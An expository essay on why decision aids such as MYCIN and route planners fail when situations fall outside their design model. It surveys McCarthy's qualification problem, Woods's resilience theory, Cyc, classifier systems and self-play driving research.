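# Brittleness of decision aids in situations outside their design model

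## What it means for a decision aid to be brittle

A decision aid is software that recommends or evaluates plans, diagnoses or actions for a person who makes the final choice. Navigation apps are decision aids, and so are programs that propose antibiotics to a physician or a new route to an airline dispatcher. Each computes its advice from a model of the task that leaves some things out. Researchers call an aid brittle if its advice can go from good to dangerous when something outside the model begins to matter, sometimes with no sign on the screen that anything has changed.

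Much of the early thinking about brittleness concerns expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's judgement in a narrow field. Buchanan's *Expert Systems*, a survey of what such programs might do aboard a space station, found that organisations used them more as "intelligent assistants" than as replacements for specialists. Under that arrangement, brittleness involves both the program and the person who decides whether to follow its suggestions, since bad advice does harm only if someone follows it.

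Consider a route planner that stores a map with the length and typical speed of each road, and recommends the route with the shortest driving time. It is a decision aid because the driver can ignore it. Its *design model* is the set of variables, relations, goals and assumptions from which it computes advice. Here these are the lengths, the speeds, the rule that time is length divided by speed, and the goal of arriving early. A *departure* is a situation that differs from the design model in a way that matters to the advice, such as a flooded underpass when the map has no entry for water. Repainting the underpass is not a departure, even though the map has no entry for paint, because it doesn't affect which route is best. The *competence envelope* is the range of situations in which the aid performs acceptably, perhaps ordinary cars on open roads in fair weather. *Brittleness* is a sharp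 loss of performance when a departure occurs, as when a planner that saved the driver ten minutes a day last week sends the car into a metre of water. *Silent failure* is bad advice that looks to the user like good advice, as when the planner shows the flooded route as the usual blue line with an arrival time to the minute.

Definitions of brittleness differ. In an early one, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called expert systems brittle because they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not recognise their own limitations. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, trace the weakness to designers, who cannot anticipate every scenario an aid will meet. McCarthy's definition includes failure without warning, but the claim that performance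 must also drop sharply goes beyond it and needs separate evidence.

### Four kinds of departure

A situation can fall outside the design model in at least four ways, and the aid's own inputs could reveal only some of them.

1. A value falls outside the expected range. The designers assumed speeds between 10 and 130 km/h, and a blizzard slows the whole region to 3. The inputs can reveal this, because the live speed feed carries the number and a one-line check would catch it, provided that somebody wrote the check.
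2. The model lacks a variable. The planner stores no bridge clearances and sends a 4.2-metre lorry under a 3.9-metre bridge. Every number that the planner reads is normal, so its inputs reveal nothing.
3. A relation has changed. The planner treats light traffic as the sign of a fast road, but during a wildfire the road is empty because the police have closed it. Each reading is again in range. The error does leave a trace afterwards, when cars fail to arrive at the predicted time, and an aid that receives arrival times could compare them with its predictions. By then some drivers have already met the roadblock.
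4. The model does not contain the goal. A driver whose passenger may go into labour wants to stay close to hospitals, while the planner minimises minutes. Only the people in the car know this, and they can tell the aid only if it has somewhere to put the information.

Which category a case falls into depends partly on how one defines the model. If the planner had a field for road closures, the wildfire would be an ordinary input, which suggests that many changed relations can also be described as missing variables. Still, when the aid gives advice, only the out-of-range value is sure to be visible in the data it already has.

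In the 1980s, Xerox lost the use of a decision aid because a relation it depended on changed. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes the aid, a prototype for diagnosing and repairing a computer disk unit whose faults consumed 30 to 50 per cent of a repair group's resources. During a three-month break in the project, a new disk with a single circuit board replaced the unit. Technicians now swapped the board and, if that did not help, returned the disk to its manufacturer, so the knowledge base written for the old disk was obsolete. Nobody was harmed, because the people who would have used the aid could see that the hardware was new.

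### MYCIN and the cholera patient

People who built expert systems complained early on that the programs could not detect the limits of their competence. *Research on Expert Systems* (Buchanan, 1981), a review by a member of the Stanford group behind the medical program MYCIN, listed among the field's shortcomings that the programs contained little knowledge of their own scope and gave users little guidance about whether a new problem suited them. The programs were narrow by design. MYCIN had about 450 rules, which had taken two years to build and debug. By the end of the decade, the list of criticisms had grown. *An Analysis of the Distinction Between Deep and Shallow Expert Systems* (Karp and Wilkins, 1989) noted that critics often dismissed the first generation of programs for lacking three abilities: to handle novel problems, to detect their own limits, and to degrade gracefully, meaning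 to get worse gradually as cases become less familiar. The paper examined how far the techniques used to build the programs were to blame.

MYCIN advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It asked for the patient's age and sex, the suspected organisms and sites of infection, symptoms and laboratory results, then recommended a course of antibiotics. It stored its knowledge as if-then rules, each with a number for the strength of the evidence. *The Organization of Expert Systems* (Stefik, Aikins and colleagues, 1982) gives an example: if the infection is a primary bacteraemia, the culture comes from a normally sterile site, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is evidence of strength 0.7 that the organism is bacteroides.

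In McCarthy's example, a user tells MYCIN that a patient has *Vibrio cholerae*, the cholera bacterium, in the intestines. The program recommends two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. McCarthy presumed that the drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up. Cholera kills by dehydration. The bacterium's toxin makes the gut pour out water and salts, and a severe case can be fatal within hours. The urgent treatment is to replace the lost fluid.

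MYCIN could not take any of this into account because its variables did not cover it. McCarthy lists their possible values as bacteria, symptoms, tests, possible sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments. They do not include illness, death, doctors or hospitals. Users answer many questions about the patient, but no variable takes a patient as its value. Bobrow and colleagues add that MYCIN had no model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a treatment helps to cure it. Without a representation of death, the program could not rank a plan that keeps the patient alive tonight above one that clears the bacteria in two weeks. In the terms used above, the model lacked a variable (fluid loss) and a goal (survival).

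This anecdote comes from a lecture and concerns cholera, which Stanford did not build MYCIN to handle, so it is weak evidence of how the program would have performed on a ward. It is still a good example of brittleness, because the site of infection was among the inputs. A rule against advising on intestinal infections would have caught the case, but evidently nobody had written one.

MYCIN behaved quite differently when it was given a bacterium outside its vocabulary. Researchers came to understand Legionnaires' disease and its bacterium only after the program was finished, and McCarthy reports that MYCIN responded to new bacteria with "unrecognized response". This reply was useless as advice, but it showed the user that the program could not handle the input. MYCIN also had some protection against missing facts. As Buchanan describes it, the program made a best guess when a fact was unknown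 and, when too many were unknown, reported that no reliable conclusion was possible. Such a check can detect only blanks in fields that the designers created, and the cholera case had no blank fields.

### Errors, faults and misplaced trust

A decision aid is brittle if it errs more often outside its competence envelope than inside it, so one bad recommendation does not establish brittleness. In a trial that Buchanan reports, MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians and a student each recommended treatment for ten meningitis cases. Eight outside experts judged whether each recommendation, and the treatment each patient had actually received, was acceptable, without knowing which came from a computer. MYCIN scored 52 out of 80, the best faculty member 50 and the student 24, and MYCIN's score did not differ significantly from those of Stanford's infectious-disease experts. The judges rejected MYCIN's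 advice 28 times in 80, but these were ordinary errors inside the envelope, because MYCIN was designed to advise on meningitis and the specialists did no better.

Brittleness also differs from a software fault. A program has a fault when it does not do what its specification requires, but a brittle program may meet a specification that is wrong about the world. Bobrow and colleagues argued that the hard part with expert systems in general was getting the specification right, and that checking the program against it did not help with that. A group at the Digital Equipment Corporation routinely sorted problem reports about R1, the company's expert system for configuring computer orders, into wrong descriptions of components, wrong configuration knowledge, incomplete configuration knowledge, input errors, and confusion by the person who filed the report. Of these categories, only incomplete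 configuration knowledge is likely to include cases of brittleness.

Excessive trust in an aid is the user's error and is separate from the aid's brittleness. A physician who knows that diarrhoea needs treatment will read MYCIN's cholera advice and look elsewhere for how to treat the diarrhoea, as McCarthy expected. The patient then survives, though MYCIN is just as brittle. When McCarthy asked experts whether it would be right to sell MYCIN to doctors for their microcomputers, some said yes, if someone kept its database current. Others thought it was nowhere near usable because it could not detect its own limitations. He suspected that this objection came partly from programmers' habit of assuming that users are idiots.

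*Common Sense Reasoning*, the last part of the same lecture, records an audience member's proposal that at least two of the program, the physician and the patient must have common sense if the patient is to be safe. McCarthy answered that with MYCIN the physician has to supply it, and that it was not clear whether the program needs it as well. His answer is uncomfortable because the program can fail without warning. A user can distrust bad advice only if something shows that it is bad. Here the physician's own knowledge of cholera did so, but with a less familiar disease the physician might have had no way to tell.

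### How a planner arrives at a plan

Stefik and colleagues define a plan as a program of actions that can achieve goals, and they require a planner to reach those goals without using excessive resources or violating constraints. An explicit-model planner does this by searching over states, actions and constraints that its designers wrote down. For the route planner, the time for a route is $T = \sum_i \ell_i / v_i$, where $\ell_i$ is the length of each road on it and $v_i$ is the speed. The program starts at the origin, keeps the shortest time found so far to each junction, and repeatedly extends the search from the unexplored junction with the smallest time until that junction is the destination. Anything that changes neither a length nor a speed has no effect on this sum, even if it matters on the road. Designers cannot include everything, because searching takes too much computing time.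 Stefik and colleagues calculated that a program taking 25 milliseconds per candidate gets through about ten factorial candidates in a day, or 3.6 million, which is the number of orders in which a van can make ten deliveries. Planners therefore rely on simplifying assumptions, and Stefik and colleagues warn that some of these will fail in any given design.

A learned planner gets its behaviour mainly from training, which adjusts a network's very large number of parameters step by step until the outputs match recorded examples or score highly in simulation. A neural driving policy uses those parameters to compute a path for the next few seconds from camera images. When a traveller asks a large language model for an itinerary, the model produces text a fragment at a time, drawing each fragment from probabilities that depend on the text so far. Either system may have learned something about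 low bridges from its training data although nobody made a field for them, and there is no list of variables to check for this. Engineers call inputs unlike the training data *out-of-distribution*. These overlap with departures but are not the same, since a purple lorry may be unlike anything in the training data and make no difference to the right route. In some hybrid systems, a language model passes the route search to an explicit-model planner and puts the result into words.

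### Three views of the problem

On one view, any decision aid with a finite model is brittle. Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, expect the model to be incomplete for any complex real-world task, whether the aid uses optimisation or expert-system techniques. The safety researcher David Woods bases a general theory of boundaries on a similar idea. If this is right, adding rules or data changes the range of situations an aid can handle, but some situations will always fall outside it.

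Others think brittleness comes from a shortage of knowledge or data, and that adding more would cure it. McCarthy's diagnosis suggests this view, since he blamed a lack of common sense and called a better understanding of common sense facts and methods the key problem facing artificial intelligence. A program that knew people can die of thirst would have recommended more than tetracycline.

The remaining view is that the remedy lies in how the person and computer are designed to work together. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied aids that let a person and a computer contribute to one solution and correct each other. This remedy is compatible with either account of the cause, but it requires that the person can still notice what the aid has missed.

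The views differ on questions that evidence can address. One is whether failure outside the model has to be sudden and silent, as in the cholera case, or whether an aid can degrade gradually or at least signal that a case is outside its model, as MYCIN did with new bacteria. If it can, the person has a chance to step in, and the finite model is less of a threat. Another is whether anything can detect a departure from the model in time, given that a missing variable or goal does not show up in the inputs. The views also differ on learned planners. Broad training data may contain much of the everyday knowledge that MYCIN lacked, which favours the shortage view, but nobody wrote down the limits of that knowledge, so users have no equivalent of McCarthy's list to read.

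## The case that every finite model leaves an aid brittle

Every model of a task leaves something out, and on the most pessimistic view this is enough to make a decision aid brittle. The view owes most to two people. McCarthy studied how a program could reason about actions. David Woods, who helped to found the field of resilience engineering after several accidents at NASA, studies how organisations and machines cope with surprises. Their ideas combine into an argument with five steps:

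1. An aid's design model is finite.
2. The world varies in ways that the model does not cover, and it keeps changing after the designers have finished.
3. Sooner or later, therefore, people will use the aid in a situation that departs from its model.
4. The aid's performance then drops suddenly.
5. The aid gives no warning of the drop.

It is uncontroversial that models are finite, since computers have limited memory and designers have limited time. The claim that the world can present situations a finite model leaves out needs evidence, and it is false for some tasks. A chess program can hold the complete rules of chess, and nothing outside the board changes how a bishop moves. In medicine or road travel, the claim is plainly true.

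Whether people will meet a departure depends on how much they use the aid. If a fraction $p$ of uses involve a departure, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one departure in $n$ uses is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a route planner with a departure on one trip in 10,000, the chance is about 10 per cent after 1,000 trips and 63 per cent after 10,000. The conclusion that people will meet a departure is therefore safe for a popular navigation app, but less safe for an aid that an engineer consults twice a year. The formula also assumes that $p$ stays the same, which is optimistic, as Xerox found with its disk-repair aid.

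The fact that every model is finite does not show that an aid will fail suddenly or without warning. If a route planner ignores headwinds, and these slow cars by at most 2 per cent, its arrival times get only slightly worse as the wind rises. MYCIN flagged a new bacterium but gave its cholera advice without a warning, and its model was finite in both cases. The claim that finite aids fail suddenly and silently therefore needs separate evidence about how those aids behave.

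### The qualification problem

McCarthy ran into the gap between model and world while trying to write down common sense. In 1960 he had proposed a program that would store its knowledge mainly as sentences of logic and choose an act by deducing that it should perform it. That deduction requires a rule for when the act will succeed. *Circumscription* gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Adding more conditions soon makes the rule almost impossible to apply, and anyone can still think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem because a full rule seemed to need an "impractical" number of qualifications.

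A route planner has the same difficulty with a rule as simple as "this road leads to the hospital". The rule holds only if the bridge is standing, the police have not closed the road, and no tree has fallen across it. Even a planner that could check for fallen trees would have to do so before the driver set off, and a tree can fall during the drive.

McCarthy uses an old puzzle to show how much an ordinary problem statement leaves unsaid. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A well-known encoding by Amarel describes each situation with three digits, which count the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000. Only 32 triples exist, so a planner can find a solution in eleven crossings almost instantly.

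Suppose someone proposes solving the puzzle by walking half a mile upstream and using the bridge. When told that the puzzle mentions no bridge, he answers that it doesn't exclude one either. If bridges are ruled out, he suggests a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When shown the official solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. McCarthy calls this man a dunce, though an inventive one, and admits that the text of the puzzle does not refute him. Leaving the bridge out of a decision aid's model makes the recommended plan needlessly slow, but if the model leaves out the leak, users may drown.

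McCarthy's proposed remedy, circumscription, is a formal rule for jumping to conclusions. The program assumes that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts it has. Let $P(x)$ mean "x prevents the crossing", let $A(P)$ be the known facts, and let $\Phi$ be any candidate list of obstacles. The rule is

$$A(\Phi) \land \forall x\,\big(\Phi(x) \rightarrow P(x)\big) \;\rightarrow\; \forall x\,\big(P(x) \rightarrow \Phi(x)\big).$$

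In words, if the list fits the facts and everything on it is an obstacle, then there are no obstacles beyond the list. When the facts imply no obstacle, the empty list fits them, and the program concludes that nothing prevents the crossing. If someone then adds that the boat has a disabling leak, the empty list no longer fits, and the program can no longer draw that conclusion. In ordinary logic, adding a fact never removes a conclusion already proved.

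This is an elegant account of how a program can act without checking for sea monsters, but it gives little protection when the situation departs from the program's model. As McCarthy writes, the conclusion is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. Convention guarantees this in a puzzle, but on a real riverbank the conclusion is a conjecture, and a cautious program might look for more facts before carrying out its plan. If the program has no information about the leak and does not check for one, it recommends the boat just as it would a sound one.

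Probabilities do not obviously help either. Some of McCarthy's contemporaries suggested treating the bridge as merely improbable. He replied that people settle on the normal reading of a problem before they consider bridges and monsters, so they usually never set up the range of possibilities that a probability requires. Similarly, if a planner calculates a 95 per cent chance of arriving by nine from variations in traffic, that figure does not account for floods.

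*Addressing the Qualification Problem in FLUX*, a later paper by Martin and Thielscher, presents a programming method in which an agent plans on the default assumption that its actions will succeed as they normally do. When an action fails, the agent reasons about those assumptions to recover. This method suits a robot that can try another door when one is stuck, but it would have helped MYCIN's cholera patient less, because the first sign that the plan had failed might have been the patient's death.

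McCarthy's examples of the qualification problem support the claim that, outside puzzles, no practical list of checkable conditions guarantees that an action will work. They don't show that no finite condition does, because one is easy to write: the boat will get you across unless something prevents it. McCarthy concedes that, taken literally, this conveys no information, and no one could check it. His argument rests on examples and is not a theorem, but a counterexample from everyday life is hard to find.

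Designers' knowledge of a field is always incomplete and somewhat simplified. They are especially prone to assume that a rule that holds in one workplace holds in others. If a route planner wrongly treats an empty road near a wildfire as a fast route, its designers may have tested it only in a city where empty roads were fast. Asking them to document the limits of their model would only partly help, because they do not know that they made this assumption.

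### Woods's theory of graceful extensibility

The situation in McCarthy's rowboat example stays fixed while the dunce thinks up objections, whereas Woods puts more weight on change. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, he describes brittleness as a rapid fall or collapse in performance when events push a system past its boundaries. He calls the opposite graceful extensibility, which is a system's ability to extend what it can do when a surprise arrives, by bringing in new resources or changing priorities. His theory covers hospitals, companies and space programmes as well as software.

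The full theory, published in 2018, consists of ten statements that Woods calls proto-theorems. Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues (2021) summarise them in *Graceful extensibility in asset management* and test them on a railway project. The theory assumes that resources are always finite and that change never stops. With finite resources, any unit (a person, team or organisation) can respond to only a limited range of demands, and continuing change means that some events will fall outside that range. The unit then has to extend its capacity to respond, and since no unit can hold enough reserves for everything, it needs help from its neighbours.

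Woods's central quantity is capacity for manoeuvre, the range a unit has left for future demands. A unit with none left is saturated. An emergency department can absorb a busy night on its own, but after a mass-casualty accident it needs staff and space from the rest of the hospital. If the other departments don't notice in time, or are indifferent, patient care in the emergency department collapses.

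A conventional route planner has very little extensibility. When an underpass floods, the program has nothing to draw on, and only the driver can help. In an interview with Increment (*Dr. David D. Woods*, 2021), Woods described a unit with no extensibility at all as "maximally brittle".

Woods also distinguishes what he calls model surprise from events that are merely rare. In the interview, he said that Hurricane Harvey brought Houston its third "one-in-500-year" flood in three years. If that estimate had been right and the years independent, the chance of three in a row would have been 1 in 125 million, so the estimate was almost certainly wrong. A planner that underestimates the probability of floods can be corrected by changing a number. That doesn't work for model surprise, where the model itself no longer matches the world. For example, a planner that doesn't represent water at all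 has no flood probability to change.

The boundaries of an aid's competence envelope also move, so a test of them can go out of date even if nobody changes the program. A route planner that passed every trial in spring may be wrong by autumn because the city has turned a through road into a bus lane. In Woods's account, the boundaries may be crisp or blurred, well modelled or misunderstood, and those in charge of a system tend to be overconfident about where they lie.

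Improving an aid might even make it more brittle. Moerman and colleagues cite earlier work by Carlson and Doyle, according to which fitting a system to expected stresses makes it robust against those stresses but fragile against unexpected ones. A route planner tuned more closely to normal traffic would then cope worse with a flood than a cruder one. That is possible, but it does not necessarily follow from the model being finite.

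Woods's theory is weaker than the claim that every finite aid is brittle. Moerman and colleagues, using wording from the theory, define brittleness as how rapidly a unit's performance declines as it nears and reaches its boundary, regardless of how well it performs far inside. By this definition, brittleness is a matter of degree. Two aids could have the same boundary, but one might collapse there while the other got slowly worse. Every system has a boundary, but concluding that an aid will collapse there requires the further premise that it cannot stretch beyond it. That premise holds for a planner that can only read its map, but is less obvious for an aid that can ask the driver a question or hand the decision back.

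### The evidence behind the theory

Woods writes that the key evidence comes from case studies. Some describe people who found ways to compensate as a system grew more brittle, and others describe systems that lost or used up that ability and failed. The cases come from intensive care, emergency medicine and military history, among other fields. They establish that such collapses happen, but unless somebody also collects the undramatic cases, they cannot show how common collapses are or whether systems with equally finite resources more often decline gently.

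Moerman and colleagues describe their study of the V250, a high-speed train for the line between Amsterdam and Brussels, as a first attempt to test the theory. The train entered commercial service on 9 December 2012, years late. The operators withdrew every V250 on 17 January 2013, after one had lost a base plate because of ice and others had kept breaking down. The researchers extracted 430 coded items from reports, videos and internal memos, narrowed them to 176, and compared these with 24 patterns that the theory predicts. They found matches for 21 of the patterns.

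This is modest support. The researchers picked the V250 because it was a known failure, and they compared the record with no rival theory. One person did all the coding, which the researchers acknowledge could have introduced confirmation bias. Capacity for manoeuvre, the quantity on which much of the theory depends, was among the three patterns that did not match, and the researchers note that it cannot yet be measured. The match for brittleness is also loose. In the theory, brittleness concerns how rapidly performance declines near a boundary. The researchers matched this to a fragile interface between train and track and to trial runs that never fully reproduced commercial service, but neither observation measures the speed of a decline. They call the theory "still in its infancy", which seems fair.

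The case also concerns a railway project with several companies and two governments, so applying its lessons to a program that recommends antibiotics requires further argument. A train operator can saturate by running out of spare trains and staff. When MYCIN gave its cholera advice, it lacked a variable but had not exhausted any resource. Woods's idea of getting stuck in an outdated approach fits decision aids better, since it concerns a model that nobody revises as the world changes.

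### The user as a filter

If an aid gives no warning, the person using it is the last check. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), long before he published the theory, Woods illustrated this role with a hypothetical computer consultant. The user starts a session, and the machine prompts the user for data and then gives a solution, perhaps with a justification, which the user accepts or overrides. The user therefore has to gather data for the machine and filter out its bad solutions. Woods left readers to judge how typical this design was, but added that developers had built expert systems this way.

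Woods doubted that people could do the filtering well. The user is responsible for the outcome but has little practical authority, because the user can only accept or reject what the machine proposes. Woods feared that users would either find grounds to reject everything or never override the machine, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. He quotes an integrated-circuit engineer who had a related complaint about design software. The program did the whole job except for five wires, but the engineer did not know why it had placed anything where it had, so the engineer had to rethink the problem from the beginning.

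Woods suggested describing the filter with two numbers, one for how well the user can tell good solutions from bad and one for how much evidence the user wants before accepting or rejecting a solution. In this model, when an aid fails silently, a user with no other information has zero ability to tell good advice from bad. If that user becomes suspicious enough to reject 30 per cent of the bad recommendations, they will also reject 30 per cent of the good ones. General warnings to be careful cannot improve on this, so the user needs another source of information, such as a view of the flooded road.

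In 1985 it was an open question how much expertise people need to recognise a situation the machine cannot handle, and Woods wrote that very little was known about what makes them good or bad at filtering out its wrong solutions. Inferring from research on automated control, he also asked whether people who no longer solve problems themselves might lose the skill they need to spot such solutions. If so, a more reliable aid could leave its users worse prepared for its failures. *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine* (Roth, Bennett and Woods, 1987) is a 47-page study of the relation between person and machine.

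### People also work from finite models

A sceptic can reply that the same argument applies equally to people. A physician's knowledge is finite and diseases change, so physicians will also meet patients their training did not cover. If finiteness makes a decision aid brittle, it makes the physician brittle too, and replacing one with the other gains nothing.

Both McCarthy and Woods accept the premise. McCarthy opens his paper by remarking that humans and intelligent programs alike must often jump to conclusions. The abstract of a lecture by Woods, published by the IEEE Control Systems Society, applies the limits imposed by finite resources and continuous change to biological, cognitive and human systems. The conclusion that departures will occur therefore applies to people as well as machines, and any difference between people and aids has to come from how each responds to a departure.

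In the Increment interview, Woods gives an example from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Existing guidelines told clinicians to respond aggressively to low blood oxygen. With the new disease, that could be an over-response, and it was unclear how soon to put a patient on a ventilator. Physicians noticed that low blood oxygen was no longer a dependable guide to treatment, formed an informal network to compare what they were seeing, and revised their practice. A program that used the old guideline would have kept recommending the aggressive response until someone rewrote the rule.

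People do not always revise their models. Woods says in the same interview that they tend to discount evidence against their model, and that the problem has grown by the time the evidence is definitive. His standard example is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, where NASA discounted signs that it was operating well outside its boundaries. The advantage of a human adviser is therefore the ability to revise, which some people use well under some conditions. Designers who assume that users will notice when a situation departs from an aid's model are relying on that ability.

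Whether a system is brittle also depends on what counts as part of it. Surfing Complexity, a blog on software operations, describes a computer service that hits a failure nobody foresaw. The on-call engineers' instructions don't cover it, so they improvise and restore the service. If the engineers count as part of the system, then the system coped with a failure that the software could not handle alone. The post adds that we cannot write software that adapts in this way. That was a judgement about the programs of 2021, and it doesn't follow from their being finite, because the engineers are finite too.

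A physician at the bedside can see that a patient is parched and ask a question that no form contains, and MYCIN could do neither. Copies of a program also share the same omissions, so a thousand hospitals running the same aid will all give the same bad advice about cholera, whereas a thousand physicians are unlikely to all have the same gap in their training. Finiteness alone explains neither difference, because the physician's model is also finite, although it happens to include dehydration.

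## The case that brittleness is a shortage of knowledge or data

On the shortage view, MYCIN mishandled the cholera case because it lacked general knowledge that any physician has, and supplying such knowledge would fix brittleness. In the 1980s, some researchers set out to write the missing knowledge down, while others built programs that discovered rules automatically. The modern version is to train a system on so many situations that few fall outside its training data.

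### Cyc

In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) described a ten-year project to encode by hand the everyday knowledge that expert systems lacked. They modelled it on what people do when their specialist knowledge runs out. People turn to more general facts, then to common sense so basic that an encyclopedia leaves it out (an object can't be in two places at once), and also to analogies. A doctor who is stuck might think of an infection as an invading army and ask how a general would contain it.

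Their worked example starts with a rule in a medical expert system. If the doctor asks, "Do you have x?" and the patient answers yes, the program concludes that the patient has x. The rule works until a patient lies, perhaps about insanity in the family. A programmer could list the topics that people lie about, but would probably overlook some, and the list would go out of date. Cyc was meant to find the exceptions itself:

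1. When someone enters the rule, Cyc asks what an interview is. The person links it to "querying", which the knowledge base already treats as a kind of two-way communication.
2. Cyc looks for a stored list of ways in which an interview can fail and finds none.
3. It moves up to more general concepts and collects their constraints. Communicating requires that the listener understands the speaker and that the speaker wants to communicate. Remembering has to be accurate.
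4. It negates each constraint. The rule now holds unless, for example, the patient misunderstood the question, misremembered the answer or did not want to give the true one.

Nobody had to anticipate lying patients specifically, because the exception follows from a general fact about communication. The knowledge base also contained a tree of human goals that listed death and thirst among the things people try to avoid, whereas McCarthy had found that none of MYCIN's variables represented death.

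The example illustrates how Cyc should work but does not test it on real diagnoses. It also runs into the qualification problem. Lenat and colleagues concede that one can always break an action into finer steps and find more exceptions, though these become less and less likely. A more serious difficulty is deciding when to look for exceptions. They suggest doing so either when someone enters the rule or when the expert system gets stuck. Waiting for MYCIN to get stuck would not have helped the cholera patient, because a rule applied and the program had an answer. Lenat and colleagues also warn that some analogies are powerful in one situation and a "fatal trap" in a nearly identical one, and give the example of treating nuclear weapons like conventional ones.

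The project team planned to first encode about 400 very different articles from a desk encyclopedia, along with the common sense needed to understand them. Other workers would then add some 30,000 articles by copying and editing similar entries, which would take about 150 person-years. In autumn 1985 each new article still required dozens of new common-sense entries, but Lenat and colleagues guessed that this would fall to about one entry per ten articles after the first few thousand. This forecast could have settled much of the argument, because if it was right, common sense would be large but exhaustible, which must be true for the shortage view to hold.

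Lenat (1995) described the hand-entered knowledge as a critical mass that would let the program gather more by reading and machine learning from the mid-1990s. He recalled that he and Shepherd had begun in 1984 with little expectation of success. A promotional overview, Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), credits a large team with "painstakingly" formalising tens of millions of rules over 35 years. But the 1985 paper proposed to judge Cyc by how much it improved the expert systems connected to it. Independent tests of that are hard to find, and the number of rules does not measure how many failures the rules prevented.

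### Holland's classifier systems

John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, proposed a different remedy in his 1986 chapter *Escaping Brittleness*. His programs would generate rules, try them out and keep those that worked. According to Frey and Slate, who later built a similar system, the basic form is a list of condition-action rules that the program applies in parallel to "messages" about which features are present.

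Suppose a route planner receives a message of four digits, which record whether there is rain, rush-hour traffic, a school holiday and roadworks. A condition consists of four symbols, each 0, 1 or #, where # matches either digit. The condition 1### therefore matches any rainy day, and its action might be to avoid the river road. When several rules match, each makes a bid

$$b = k\,s\,S,$$

where $S$ is the rule's strength, $s$ is the fraction of its symbols that are not #, and $k$ is a small constant. A winning rule pays its bid to the rules whose earlier messages led to it, and collects any reward that follows. Its new strength is $S - b + \text{income}$. Rules that lead to good routes get stronger, including those that act several steps before the reward arrives.

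A genetic algorithm creates new rules by choosing strong rules as parents and swapping parts of their conditions. Crossing 1##0 with #01# at the midpoint gives 1#1# and #0#0. The offspring replace weak rules and must build up their own strength. Over time, a general rule such as 1### can come to cover rainy days that the program has never encountered, while a more specific rule such as 1##1 outbids it when rain coincides with roadworks. This provides a fallback from specific to general knowledge, as in Cyc, without anyone having to write it.

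In *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*, Bull and Kovacs quote a claim by Holland and his co-authors that learning classifier systems can perform and learn without the brittleness of most expert systems. Frey and Slate's test bears on only part of that claim. They used 20,000 different patterns, each labelled with one of 26 categories. A program that does well on new patterns has generalised within those categories, but the test can't show what it would do with a pattern outside them.

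Learning from experience also has a drawback that Cyc avoids. The planner's message has no digit for water, so recombination cannot produce a rule about floods. Even with that digit, the program learns that a flooded road is bad only after a route through one turns out badly, and by then a driver may be in the water. The method is therefore hard to justify on real roads, but easier to justify in a simulator, where a crash harms no one.

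### Training on simulated variety

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural driving policy trained in the Gigaflow simulator on 1.6 billion km of driving, or about 9,500 years. Training took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The policy drives the car itself, so it is not a decision aid as defined here, but it is a good test of whether variety in training alone can widen a competence envelope.

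The team trained one policy by self-play, without any human driving data. Copies of the policy controlled all the road users, up to 150 in each simulated world. The team used eight maps with 136 km of road in total, and stretched, sheared and flipped them at random. They also varied the size of each vehicle and how much weight its policy gave to collisions, red lights, comfort and other factors. Some cars drove cautiously and a few went against the traffic. Each copy received its own settings but not those of its neighbours, so it had to cope with drivers whose behaviour it could not predict.

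The researchers then tested the policy, without further training, on three benchmarks with other kinds of traffic. Two of them, nuPlan and Waymax, also had maps that were new to it. The policy scored 93.8 on nuPlan and 99.16 on Waymax, where the best earlier planners had scored 92.2 and 94.3. It also beat the previous best on CARLA, whose maps the team had adapted for training. The earlier planners were specialists, trained or designed by hand for each benchmark. This is the strongest evidence so far for the shortage view, since a policy trained on distorted synthetic maps outperformed specialists on recorded city streets.

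The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. The team reviewed them all and judged that the policy could have avoided only five, because in the rest either the car was already in a collision when the scenario began, typically with a pedestrian, or simulated drivers did something the car could not avoid, such as swerving into it. Each scenario covers less than 100 metres, so the whole test amounts to under 4,410 km, or at least one avoidable collision per 880 km. The scenes include merges, unprotected turns and pedestrians, so they are probably harder than an average stretch of road, and a simulated touch is not always a reportable crash. Still, the test is far too short to establish that failures are rare by the standards of human driving.

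The study's best-known figure, 17.5 years or 3 million km between incidents, comes from Gigaflow's own simulator. For that measurement the researchers reduced the random noise and set every vehicle to put safety first, so the figure describes performance well within the conditions the system was designed for. They acknowledge that all their work was in simulation and largely left out perception. The policy is given the positions and speeds of other road users, along with lanes, road edges, stop lines and obstacles. It can route around a blocked road 156 metres ahead, and could presumably do the same for a flood if another component reported the water as an obstacle.

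Later work suggests that scale was not the only factor. *CaRL* (2025) reports a score of 93.1 on nuPlan with a thousandth of Gigaflow's data, but cautions that a simplified simulator may be easier than the original problem. *TerraZero* (2026) presents what may be the first policy trained only by self-play to outscore the top specialist planners on nuPlan. This seems to conflict with Gigaflow's result, unless newer specialists had overtaken it. *TerraZero* also says the benchmark samples 14 common scenario types and measures in-distribution driving, so a high score is weak evidence of how a policy handles departures from that distribution.

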